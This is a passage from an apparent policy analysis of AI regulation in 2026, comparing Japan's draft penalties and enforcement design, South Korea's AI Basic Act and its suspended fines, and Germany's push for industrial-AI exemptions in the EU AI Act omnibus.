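The group deliberately kept the penalties indirect. Suppose a developer releases a model that gives detailed help with attacks on power grids, and has done little to prevent it. Under the outline, the developer is not punished for the release itself. The government can demand information, and the developer commits an offence if it refuses. If officials find the safeguards too weak, they can recommend better ones and then order them, and the developer faces a penalty if it defies the order. A developer that cooperates at each stage can avoid any penalty, even if its original safeguards were poor.

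This step-by-step escalation is common in Japanese business law, as the institutional explanation would have predicted. It suits firms that want to avoid trouble with a ministry but is less well suited to fast-moving accidents, because officials must notice a problem and ask about it before any penalty is possible. One member of the working group raised the possibility of emergency orders and direct punishment where public safety is at stake, but the outline rejects direct penalties for acts or omissions in developing and using AI.

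On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel published the outline of an amendment bill. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that the planned bill would require providers of advanced AI to prevent cyberattacks, a duty apparently aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic. It also reports that the government wants to finalise the bill early and submit it to the Diet. *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家 and citing the news agency Kyodo, adds that developers and operators would have to report serious accidents, and gives loss of control over AI as a reason for the change.

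The size of the penalties is less certain. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for businesses that disobey orders, up to a year in prison for individuals, and on-site inspections. Jiji Press reported the new penalties without amounts, and the outline of 18 November did not set them, so these figures are provisional. They are plausible, however, because Japan's data protection law sets the same maximum fine for companies and the same maximum prison term for defying its regulator's orders.

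| | Japan (draft) | EU AI Act | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Threshold undecided | 10²⁵ computing operations or more | 10²⁶ computing operations or more |
| What leads to a penalty | Failing to report, or defying an order | Breaching a duty | Breaching a duty |
| Maximum fine | 100 million yen, on Faisal's account | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million |

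A developer with sales of $10 billion could be fined $300 million in the EU, almost 500 times the reported Japanese maximum of 100 million yen. The Japanese fine is less than the cost of a modest safety team, so for a company of that size the deterrent would have to come from the prison terms, inspections and publicity. Prison terms will worry managers in a Tokyo office more than those at a headquarters in San Francisco.

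The burden would also fall mostly on foreign companies. The group wants the law to cover any overseas service with a certain level of use in Japan. It doubts that firms that only build someone else's model into their own products should have the same duties, and it may exempt specialised services whose design makes them low-risk. The change would have little effect on a Japanese hospital, bank or carmaker, so ageing gives the government no strong reason to resist it.

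The group has yet to set the threshold that determines whether Japanese developers come under the law. Members heard that the number of computing operations will become a worse guide to a model's ability as models need less computation to reach the same level, and that tests of ability may have to supplement it. A threshold just above the strongest Japanese model would support the competition explanation, because it would suggest that the government was protecting a domestic industry.

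The working group questioned six companies at its November meeting: NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic Japan, Google and OpenAI Japan. Anthropic called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported binding rules for the most advanced developers, requiring reports on serious incidents and a risk report every six months. Google asked the group to avoid rigid rules and pre-release duties, and to limit incident reports to serious actual damage in Japan. SB Intuitions, which develops language models for the SoftBank group, wanted the rules to bind foreign and domestic providers equally, because otherwise the burden would fall on firms that take precautions in Japan. The outline contains something for each of them, including protection for trade secrets, coverage of foreign providers and consistency with rules abroad.

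Competition seems to have affected Japan differently here than it does in the simple game. The group treated California's and the EU's laws as a reason to legislate and did not propose to undercut them. It wanted Japanese duties to match theirs so that global companies would not face conflicting demands. As with the Brussels effect, a developer that already complies in the largest markets would gain little from lighter rules in Japan. Imitation explains the group's approach at least as well as competition does, since the LDP's lawyers had also pointed to foreign laws when they proposed binding rules in 2024.

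Japan's government proposed penalties in the same year that yields on its bonds reached record highs, whereas the pressure explanation predicted looser guidance as interest costs rose. The explanation could still hold if the government acted because a heavily indebted state has the most to lose from an AI disaster, but officials have cited danger to life, cyberattacks and AI systems getting out of control, not the cost to the treasury.

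### Takaichi at the French meeting

On 9 November, between the working group's first and second meetings, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi joined an international meeting on AI security, hosted by the French government, by video link. According to Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), she said that advanced AI was creating new security problems, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and that countries had to cooperate because the effects cross borders. She also wanted discussion of how to encourage innovation while dealing with risks, and said Japan hoped to host an AI summit soon. The next day, digital minister Toshiharu Furukawa said she had told the meeting that Japan planned to review its AI law and related rules.

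Japan's prime minister did not sign the final document, according to Ziegler (2026), *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, a report on a German-language site about Japan. Jiji Press mentions no document, so the claim rests on a single account. If it is right, it shows that the government prefers to control the wording of its own rules. Not signing would be weak evidence of reluctance to regulate, because two days later her officials put a draft with duties, orders and penalties before the working group.

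### Removing barriers to AI at work

While part of the government was drafting new duties, the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council began discussing in late November how to ease rules that hinder AI and self-driving vehicles. It aims to promote economic growth and revive regional communities, and plans to make recommendations around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*. Takaichi asked the council to concentrate on "creating an environment in which companies can take on new challenges". Her government also plans to review more than 16,000 laws, regulations and other rules to accommodate AI, according to Ziegler's *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026).

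This review is the best evidence for the pressure explanation in Japan. It concerns deployment rules, where the explanation is strongest, and it began when the government's borrowing costs were high. The choice of self-driving vehicles also fits, because bus and lorry drivers are scarce, especially in the rural areas that the council wants to revive. Local bus routes have no foreign competitors, so competition gives the government no reason to loosen the rules for them. But Japan's carmakers do compete abroad and want to test self-driving cars at home before exporting them, so the choice fits the competition explanation too. If the recommendations of May 2027 also cover home care, nursing and construction, which export little, ageing will look like the more likely motive.

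The number of rules under review, 16,000, is a poor measure of how much protection people will lose, because it includes rules that can be changed without reducing safety. Some old rules block AI by accident. For example, a rule that a qualified person must inspect a bridge by eye may have made sense before drones and image recognition, and it could be rewritten to require an equally reliable inspection without making anyone less safe. Replacing a doctor's check of a diagnosis with a company's assurance, however, could leave patients with less protection.

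The review also affects the grid, because in three of its four cells the working group relies on existing laws and guidelines to protect people, and the government is now searching those same laws for obstacles to AI. Protection against a faulty medical program or a biased hiring tool could therefore weaken even if the AI Promotion Act doesn't change. *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026) reports that a government panel began discussing liability for AI in the week that the amendment outline appeared. Clear liability could make up for some of the lost protection, since a firm that must pay for the harm its system does has a reason to test it, but a narrow liability rule would reduce protection further.

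### Who would enforce the new duties

The Cabinet Office secretariat that presented AI as the answer to the labour shortage in July also serves the working group on safety duties. In the autumn of 2026, its officials produced a draft with duties and penalties within two weeks of the group's first meeting. Promotion did not crowd out oversight at that stage, though that might be expected when one office handles both. However, supervising frontier developers requires engineers for years, rather than the small team and few months needed to draft a law.

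Most of that work would presumably fall to Japan's AI Safety Institute. The government set it up in February 2024, soon after Britain and the United States founded theirs, within a public body called the Information-technology Promotion Agency. It evaluates the safety of models, writes guidance on how to test them and works with its foreign counterparts. The working group wants to expand the institute's role by law but has not decided by how much.

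The institute's capacity is unusually important because the Japanese draft's penalties are indirect. A developer becomes liable only after the government has asked for a report or ordered a change. Under a law that punished breaches directly, it would also have to consider that a breach might come to light years later, in court or after an accident. Officials can request reports or order changes only if they know enough about a model to suspect a problem and judge whether its safeguards are adequate. If the institute lacks engineers who can test the strongest models, the government will issue few orders and the penalties will seldom apply.

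## South Korea's AI Basic Act and its postponed penalties

South Korea passed an AI law with penalties and then suspended them, whereas Japan started with guidance and is now drafting penalties. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. This made South Korea the second jurisdiction after the EU with a comprehensive AI law, according to *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026). Lee Jae Myung, who became president in June 2025, inherited the Act, but his government wrote the enforcement decree that fills in the details and decided to suspend the fines.

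Like other Korean framework acts, this one combines promotion and regulation. Lawmakers say that 80 to 90 per cent of it promotes industry, as Seungmin Helen Lee (2026) reports in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, written for the Stimson Center, an American think tank. The state must support data centres, technical standards and training, and firms need no official approval before releasing a system. The regulatory duties fall on firms that develop AI or build someone else's AI into a product. A shop that offers customers a chatbot based on a bought-in model has to comply, but a company does not have to comply merely because its staff use AI to summarise internal documents, as the lawyer 이 (2026) explains in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*.

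### Duties for three kinds of AI

The law firm Cooley summarises most of the Act's duties. The full definition of high-performance AI comes from 윤 (2026), *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니*.

| | What it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Systems that produce text, images, sound or video | Tell users in advance, and label the output, more clearly where people could mistake it for reality |
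| High-impact AI | Systems that significantly affect life, safety or basic rights, in fields such as health care, energy, transport and hiring | Check before release whether the system is high-impact, explain its results, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records |
| High-performance AI | Systems trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations that also use the most advanced technology and could seriously endanger basic rights | Identify, assess and reduce risks, monitor the system and report to the ministry |

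The duties on generative and high-impact AI are deployment rules, while those on high-performance AI are frontier safety rules. The computing threshold for high-performance AI is ten times the EU's and is only one of three conditions. In the EU, a model above the threshold counts as risky unless its developer shows otherwise. In South Korea, the developer of a model above the threshold can still argue that the model is no longer among the most advanced or poses no serious danger.

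The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $21,000. Cooley lists three grounds for it: failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a local representative where a foreign firm needs one, and defying a corrective order or refusing an inspection. If a company sells diagnostic software but has a poor risk-management plan, the Ministry of Science and ICT therefore has to find the problem and order a correction, and can fine the company only if it disobeys. Japan's working group proposed the same indirect approach.

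One test for whether a firm needs a local representative is yearly revenue of 1 trillion won. The maximum Korean fine for a firm of that size is 0.003 per cent of its revenue. The EU's 3 per cent would be 30 billion won, a thousand times as much.

### All roar, no bite

The best-known criticism of the decree is *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, the privacy lawyer Min's response to the draft of 8 September 2025. Min accuses the government of delaying the law's consequences and shrinking its reach. The ministry could have added to the list of high-impact uses but chose not to, and it set the computing threshold so high that Min thinks very few models would ever meet it. It also exempted firms that use an AI system from separate duties if the developer had already met its own. The government even renamed the supervising body from the National AI Committee to the National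 AI Strategy Committee.

The last of these is minor, but the relief for firms that use AI matters. Suppose a bank buys a general scoring program and uses it to refuse loans. The developer may have done everything the law requires for the uses it had in mind and still know nothing about the bank's customers. The Federation of Korean Industries, which represents big business, sees the same problem. It wants a firm that turns an ordinary office system into a high-impact one to take over responsibility for the risks, according to 박동해 (2026), in *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의*.

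Min puts most weight on the grace period. According to its documents, the ministry aimed for an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". Min expected the grace period to last several years, whereas the updated draft of 12 November 2025 set a minimum of one year. The final version suspends fact-finding investigations as well as fines, which is more than Min described.

The suspension of investigations matters more to a large firm than the postponement of fines. A fine of 30 million won would hardly influence it even if the fine were certain. An order to correct or suspend a service could cost it far more, and the ministry can seldom justify an order without first establishing the facts.

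Lee's government is only partly responsible for the Act's weakness. Parliament set the maximum fine in 2024, under his predecessor, so even a strict decree would have left the penalties weak. Civic groups also objected to the weak penalties, as Jie (2026) reports in *Why South Korea is vying to be first to regulate AI*.

### The case for giving firms time

The ministry says it wants "minimum regulation" and that firms need time to prepare. This is a reasonable concern. In December 2025 the Startup Alliance, an industry group, surveyed 101 Korean AI start-ups and found that 98 per cent were not ready to comply. Jie quotes a developer who asked the ministry whether its product counted as high-impact and got only vague answers. Some firms postponed product launches because they did not know which rules applied. Punishing companies for breaking rules they cannot interpret would teach them little,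 and small firms without lawyers would suffer most.

The ministry also opened a help desk and issued guidelines on high-impact AI, labelling and advanced AI safety. Amazon's cloud business has praised this approach as a model for other countries (심, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*), though it has to comply with the act and so probably welcomes a year without fines.

This defence depends on the ministry using the time to make the rules clear, and the ministry has been slow. By September 2026 the help desk had received 461 online queries, 212 of them about transparency, and firms were still unsure what to label, as 조 (2026) reports in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. The ministry published draft notices on the duties for high-impact AI in March and on high-performance AI in July, but had finalised neither by the end of October. It is also rewriting its criteria for high-impact AI,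 which it hopes to finish in January 2027 and promises to finish by the middle of that year, according to 서울신문's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026).

The grace period can end on 22 January 2027 at the earliest, so the ministry may be explaining the rules in the same month it could start enforcing them. The later it explains them, the stronger the case for an extension. By early December 2026 the ministry did not appear to have announced an extension or an end date. Helen Lee recommends phasing in enforcement, with higher fines, instead of another general delay.

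### What regulators can do in the meantime

The suspension has an exception for serious social harm, such as loss of life or human-rights violations, according to the US Commercial Service's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The ministry could therefore investigate a fatal error by a medical system now, but the exception would not give it grounds to look for the same error before anyone died. The exception is also unlikely to cover a hiring program that ranks women lower, because nobody may notice the bias.

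Other laws still apply in full. Making a sexually explicit deepfake in order to distribute it can bring five years in prison, and the election law bans campaign deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote. These laws cover some of what the AI Basic Act leaves out. When users of Grok, the American company xAI's chatbot, turned ordinary photographs into sexual images in January 2026, the only protections the Act gave victims were a requirement to label the images and a fine of up to 30 million won for the company.

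Min predicted that the real supervision of AI would come from privacy law, and events since then support this. An amended Personal Information Protection Act took effect on 11 September 2026. According to CyberEyeQ's newsletter *South Korea PIPA Takes Effect* (2026), it makes chief executives ultimately responsible for data protection and raises the maximum fine from 3 to 10 per cent of turnover for the worst cases, such as repeated serious violations or an incident that affects 10 million people. In such cases, a firm with a turnover of 1 trillion won could be fined up to 100 billion won, more than 3,000 times the maximum under the AI Basic Act.

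South Korea was therefore tightening its privacy law while delaying penalties under the AI Basic Act. A government that put growth above everything else would probably have eased both laws, since AI developers depend on data. The difference more likely comes from who enforces each law. The privacy commission has no industry to promote, whereas the science ministry has to both promote the AI industry and regulate it. But privacy law protects only personal data, so it does little about a faulty traffic system or a model that helps criminals attack a power grid.

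### Motives for the delay

Ageing helps to explain why Lee's government promotes AI. The government wants South Korea to join the United States and China as one of the top three AI powers. It also set a target of 3 per cent for potential growth, the rate at which an economy can grow without overheating. Potential growth has fallen partly because the workforce is shrinking, and Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang found that the country's AI plans treat the technology as a way to get more output from scarce labour.

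Ageing is much harder to connect with the grace period. The officials whom Jie quotes talk about firms' readiness and competitiveness, and none of them mentions births or pensions. Competitiveness was also one reason to bring the Act into force on time. Lim Mun-yeong, then vice chairman of the presidential AI council, said "We can't delay indefinitely", because further delay would weaken the country in the global AI race. Officials hoped that regulating early could help South Korea write the world's rules, and that firms would benefit from knowing the law in advance. The first hope is doubtful because South Korea lacks the large market and strict rules that give the EU its influence abroad.

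Public debt is an even weaker explanation. In his budget speech on 2 November 2026, Lee said that the deficit would shrink from 3.9 per cent of GDP to 0.1 per cent in 2027 and that debt would fall from 51.6 to 48.3 per cent. He also promised 21.3 trillion won for AI, chips and data centres, nearly twice the 2026 amount (Stan, 2026, *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*). A boom in chip exports has raised tax revenue, and the extra money will provide most of a new 162.3 trillion won fund. Parliament passed the budget on 2 December and left the science ministry's AI spending at the proposed 9.4 trillion won, an increase of about 85 per cent (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*).

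South Korea also does not fit the argument that governments loosen rules when they cannot afford subsidies, because it pays large subsidies and still suspended its penalties. The chip boom may end and pension costs will rise, so a far-sighted finance ministry would still worry. But the government's attitude to the Act did not become stricter as its finances improved. In September 2026, while American AI companies were debating a slowdown, officials said that South Korea had no room to slow down. According to a ZDNet Korea headline of 16 November, the government promised to refine the Act so that it supports business innovation.

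The chip boom also does little to explain the lenient enforcement. It gives the government money to promote AI and a stake in global demand for it, but Korean manufacturers sell memory chips to data centres around the world, and those sales do not depend on whether a Korean chatbot carries a label.

Lobbying by AI firms fits the timing better. Companies had asked for more time since early 2025, and one lawmaker proposed postponing the Act until January 2029. Helen Lee writes that the government included the grace period partly in response and partly because the EU's law was running late. But the Startup Alliance's survey cannot have prompted the decision, since it came out a month after the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year.

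American trade pressure plausibly influenced the decision to postpone penalties, but there is little direct evidence that it did. In a joint statement in November 2025, South Korea promised that its digital laws would not discriminate against American companies. The statement mentioned network fees and rules for online platforms, but not the AI Basic Act. The ministry had also raised the possibility of a grace period in September, before the statement. The US Commercial Service, which helps American exporters, describes the Act as flexible and the country as attractive.

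The United States affects Korean policy more visibly through access to its models. In June 2026 Washington placed an export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5. Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, reports that Ha Jung-woo, who now holds Lim's former post, said such controls could return at any time and that the country had to be able to build frontier models itself. Korea's fear in this case is losing access to models, rather than losing firms as in the game between two governments. That fear leads the government to spend on a national model, and could also make it reluctant to burden the company that builds it.

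The institutional explanation predicted a law that combined promotion of AI with duties and was enforced gently from the start. South Korea took this approach while its debt was modest. Lobbying and delays in the EU help explain why the government formally suspended penalties rather than quietly enforcing the law leniently.

### The amendments of 2026

The first changes to the Act promoted AI further. Since 21 July 2026 public bodies have had to give priority consideration to AI products and services when they buy, and the state must support people who have difficulty using AI, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). A new scheme confirms which products qualify as AI for public purchasing. These changes do not alter firms' duties. Priority purchasing gives AI suppliers a customer, so a government with money can use it to speed up adoption without relaxing any protection.

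Lawmakers filed nine bills between 22 June and 3 August. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes eight of them.

| Proposed change | Main sponsor's party | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The state designates and manages models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety | People Power Party | Tightens |
| Firms limit in advance what AI agents may do, and manage the risks of connecting them to other systems | Democratic Party | Tightens |
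| Public bodies review security and control access before they use AI | Democratic Party | Tightens |
| AI that strongly influences how employers assign or manage workers becomes high-impact | Progressive Party | Tightens |
| Children and teenagers join the groups that the state must protect from harm | Not stated | Adds protection |
| Firms may train AI on data that is not personal | Democratic Party | Loosens |
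| Simple edits, such as colour correction, need no AI label | Democratic Party | Loosens |
| Developers add labels that machines can read, and service providers add labels that people can read | People Power Party | Divides an existing duty |

Four of the bills tighten the Act and two loosen it. The governing Democratic Party sponsored both bills that loosen it and two of those that tighten it. The two that loosen it concern labels and training data, which matter to software and media companies. Neither offers relief to care homes, hospitals or builders, where the pressure explanation implies it would come first. The bill on managing workers would add duties for AI in the workplace. Its sponsors cite job security, and most South Koreans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

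The bill on dangerous models resembles Japan's plan in targeting severe risks and leaving most uses of AI alone. It would let the state act on the danger a model poses, whereas the decree starts from the amount of computing used to train it. Under the bill, the state could designate a small model that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, even though it would fall below the decree's threshold. The bill's sponsors, from the conservative opposition, argue that powerful models now pose real new threats to national security and that the Act has no separate system for managing them.

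By 6 November, members had filed 477 AI bills in the current Assembly, at more than four times the monthly rate of the previous one. Many Korean bills lapse without a vote, so these are better evidence of politicians' concerns than of future law. The presidential AI council responded on 6 November by adopting a framework to keep new laws consistent with the AI Basic Act, according to 조 (2026) in *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*. The government's national AI ethics principles, published in August, have no legal force, as Lee Gyu-lee (2026) notes in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*.

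On 29 October the Federation of Korean Industries asked the ministry for 19 changes. It wants companies that build AI for their own staff to be able to share it with sister companies without taking on the duties of a commercial provider. It also wants a narrower definition of generative AI, because the present one could cover a program that merely calculates a score. Other requests would make the rules firmer. The federation wants the ministry to finalise its overdue notices, and it wants developers to be required to give business customers information about risks, which they now only have to make an effort to provide. In exchange, firms would no longer have to publish their safety measures, so hospitals, for example, would get more information about the software they buy but their patients would get less.

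### Six evaluators

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024, a month before the Act passed. It has six people doing technical evaluations of models, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States, according to 이데일리's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026). Its budget and computing power are also well below those of its British, American and Japanese counterparts.

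The wider safety budget is small too. 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, reports figures that Lee Ju-hee, a governing-party lawmaker, obtained from the science ministry. For 2027 the ministry planned 27.4 billion won for AI safety and trust, including testing, work on deepfakes and ethical assessments, so the institute can receive only part of it. The ministry planned 6.1 trillion won for models, computing and data, 224 times as much, up from 36 times in 2024.

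The comparison overstates the neglect of safety, since chips cost far more than staff. A single purchase of advanced processors accounts for 3.85 trillion won. The same budget funds AI that detects hacking, which a broader definition might count as safety spending. Growth rates are a fairer measure. Spending on performance and infrastructure was to rise by 116 per cent, and spending on safety by 36 per cent. Funding for oversight is therefore growing, but much more slowly than funding for promotion, which is a mild form of crowding out.

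South Korea's oversight of AI is weak because the government preferred to spend on other things, not because it was short of money. Multiplying the safety budget by ten would take less than 3 per cent of the Ministry of Science and ICT's AI spending. The ministry drew up a record budget and moved savings from cuts elsewhere to its AI priorities, according to 김주은 (2026), in *과기정통부 역대 최대 규모 2027년 예산안 발표*.

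That preference will soon affect frontier safety rules directly. The 3.85 trillion won will buy 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation processors, which the ministry wants to use to develop a model that can compete with the world's best, as 서 (2026) reports in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. If each processor sustained 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second during training, together they would reach the decree's threshold of 10²⁶ in 23 days, or in less than eight months at a tenth of that speed. Min's prediction that very few models would ever qualify may prove wrong in South Korea itself, and the first Korean model to qualify could be one that the state paid for. The ministry that funds it would also have to decide whether its safeguards are good enough, with advice from an institute that has six evaluators.

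## Germany's push to exempt industrial AI from EU rules

Unlike South Korea's government, which could suspend penalties under its own AI law, Germany's cannot change the EU AI Act alone. Only the EU's legislators can amend it, so Chancellor Friedrich Merz's government had to seek changes in Brussels. In October 2025 it asked for a delay to the Act's duties on high-risk AI, and by April 2026 it wanted the EU to exempt industrial AI from the Act where possible. In the AI omnibus, EU legislators granted the delay and made a special arrangement for machinery.

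### From a delay to an exemption

The EU's AI Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first group is systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The second group is AI safety components in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, if the product needs an independent inspection before sale.

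On 23 October 2025 the German government sent Brussels a position paper on the EU's digital laws. According to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*, its most important request on AI was to delay the duties for both groups by a year. Germany also wanted to abolish the fundamental rights assessment that public bodies and some companies must make before using high-risk AI, and to widen exemptions for research and smaller firms. In this account, machinery came up only as an example of a term that EU laws define differently.

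France supported the delay. *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (Armangau and Genovese, 2025) quotes the two countries' digital ministers at a summit in Berlin on 18 November. Anne Le Hénanff of France said that the United States and China were leading the AI race and that Europe could not risk hindering its own companies. Karsten Wildberger of Germany said he preferred a "learn-by-mistakes" approach, in which firms build products first and then check carefully whether they are safe. This approach goes further than a delay, because the Act, like German product law, requires the checks before a product goes on sale. The European Commission published its proposal the next day.

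Germany's demands grew while the other governments and the European Parliament were negotiating. On 19 April 2026 Merz opened the Hannover Messe, the world's largest industrial fair. He promised to free industrial AI, if possible, from the "current, too narrow corset" of the EU's rules, according to heise online's *Chancellor Merz*. He wanted more freedom for industrial AI than for consumer AI, according to Rinke and Burger (2026), in *Germany's Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation*. The next day Wildberger (2026), in *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, Dr. Karsten Wildberger*, complained that the member states' joint position did not go far enough. He wanted no double requirements for high-risk AI, especially in industries the EU already regulated.

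Negotiators had expected to finish in late April but disagreed over the products in Annex I, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Early on 7 May they reached a deal that took machinery out of the main regime. The timing suggests that German pressure mattered, since Chancellor Merz had raised the same issue less than three weeks before. But Hartmut Rauen of VDMA, the German machine makers' association, credited an initiative in the European Parliament as well as Merz.

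Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the member states on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Without it, the Annex III duties would have begun on 2 August.

### What the omnibus changed

The table compares Germany's known requests with the final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The request about national supervisors comes from the Council of the EU's *(Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), a working paper that collects governments' comments from February 2026. The other requests come from heise online's account of the October paper.

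| | German request | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring (Annex III) | One year's delay | Delay of 16 months, to 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products (Annex I) | One year's delay | Delay of 12 months, to 2 August 2028 |
| Assessment of effects on fundamental rights | Abolish | Kept, with a standard questionnaire |
| Simpler quality management for the smallest firms | Extend to all small and medium-sized firms | Extended to those without partner or linked companies |
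| Exemption for research | Extend to real-world use | Unchanged, but more products qualify for real-world testing |
| Criteria for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Look beyond computing power | Unchanged |
| Deadline for setting up national supervisors | Extend, or pause EU legal action | Unchanged |

Germany got the delay and some relief for smaller firms but failed to abolish the fundamental-rights assessment. Heise online had warned that Germany's request for smaller firms could exempt 99 per cent of EU companies from many duties. The final law only lets them meet parts of one duty, quality management, in a simpler way.

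The omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. For products in Section A, such as toys and medical devices, the Act applies alongside the product's own safety law. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, almost none of the Act applies directly, and the EU writes matching requirements into the law on that product instead.

If a robot arm has a camera that stops the arm when a person comes too close, the camera software is a safety component. Under the original AI Act, the manufacturer would have had to meet both the Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation, although one inspection could have covered both. Now it has to meet only the Machinery Regulation, but the Commission must add AI requirements to that regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the Act's rules on managing risk, checking data, keeping records,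 human oversight, accuracy, security, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, and must provide a level of protection "consistent with" the Act.

The AI Act omnibus changed which law sets the duties for high-risk AI in machinery. The article that classifies safety components as high-risk still applies to machinery, and the new requirements are for the systems it classifies that way. The Federation of German Industries (BDI) therefore overstates the change when it writes in *AI Act Omnibus* (2026) that AI systems under the Machinery Regulation will no longer automatically count as high-risk.

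Fewer AI systems will count as safety components, in machinery or any other product. The new definition leaves out AI that firms use solely for convenience, efficiency, automation or quality control, unless a failure would endanger people's health and safety. Software that schedules a metal press to save electricity would normally fall outside the definition, but it would still be high-risk if an error could start the press while someone was reaching into it.

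Other products in Section A stay under the AI Act. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where product-specific law already gives equal or better protection, and may limit the Act's duties there as long as overall protection does not fall. BDI complains that companies in many sectors still face overlapping requirements.

The omnibus also tightened some rules. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if that is their purpose or if they lack reasonable safeguards against it. Legislators also rejected a Commission proposal to drop a registration requirement. Suppliers who decide that their own system in a sensitive field is not high-risk must still enter it in a public EU database, though with less paperwork, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026).

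### Simplification or weaker protection

Rauen argues that the EU can simplify the rules without opening loopholes because it already regulates machine safety strictly, "including the use of AI". He has a good point, since the Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, already requires an independent check of safety components whose behaviour develops through machine learning. The lawyers Ahmadi and Haas (2026) expect manufacturers to follow mainly their own sector's safety rules, with equivalent protection. They add that manufacturers must assess risks against the current state of science and technology even before technical standards exist.

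EU legislators were less sure that there was much duplication. In the recitals, which explain the reasons for a law, they wrote that the AI Act complements product law "without duplicating" it. Five recitals later they wrote that applying the Act and the Machinery Regulation together "might lead to overlaps". The original Act also let manufacturers cover AI risks in the risk and quality management they already carried out. The burden on a machine maker was therefore real but probably smaller than the phrase "double regulation" suggests.

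In a November 2025 letter, three civil-rights groups told the Commission that its plans "go far beyond mere simplification" and would significantly reduce existing protections. Those early plans also covered data protection and online privacy, which are now in a separate package still under negotiation. The letter also predates the arrangement for machinery, so it is not direct evidence about the final law.

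The final law supports part of their complaint. No product-safety law covers software that ranks job applicants, so postponing its duties removes no duplication. The delay gives suppliers 16 more months without having to test for bias or provide for human oversight under the Act. The Act also exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly, so a hiring program that first goes on sale in November 2027 can stay on sale for years without meeting the new requirements. According to the recitals, this exemption also covers new units of an existing model.

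Legislators justified the delay by saying that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up supervisors. The first reason is sound, since firms can hardly prove compliance with standards that don't exist. The second is awkward for Germany, which gained a delay partly because governments, including its own, were late in setting up supervisors.

The strongest objection to the machinery exemption is that the Commission does not have to carry over some of the original Act's duties. The Act required employers to tell workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI in the workplace, and to assign trained people to oversee it. Neither duty still applies to AI in machinery, and neither is on the list that the Commission must carry over. German works councils have their own legal rights to information about new technology, but many small firms have no works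 council. The Act's fines no longer apply either, and manufacturers now face whatever penalties each country sets under machinery law.

A gap could also open in 2028 if the Commission misses its deadline, or if Parliament or the member states reject its draft, because AI in machinery would then have to meet only the general machinery rules. Delays are common, and late standards were the main reason for the omnibus. If the Commission delivers on time, the arrangement will be close to what industry says it is, at least for the manufacturer's duties. The data requirements will be a good test, because a safety camera trained mostly on pictures of standing adults may fail to recognise someone in a wheelchair. The machinery rules will protect that person fully only if they require more varied data.

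### What ministers and industry gave as reasons

In Hannover, Merz defended his plan by saying that AI would make production more efficient, cut costs and strengthen industry's competitiveness. The chancellery's summary, *Hannover Messe creates solutions for the challenges of the future* (Bundesregierung, 2026), gives the same reasons and does not mention ageing, a shortage of workers or the budget.

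A speech Merz gave the next day is more telling, because it covered both ageing and AI. In *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz* (2026), he announced a major health reform to companies that had promised to invest in Germany, then a pension reform, and then income tax relief planned for January 2027. He discussed AI later and did not connect it with any of these measures. He spoke about keeping production, jobs and prosperity in Germany and acknowledged that many people feared losing their jobs to AI, which is nearly the opposite of the argument from scarce labour.

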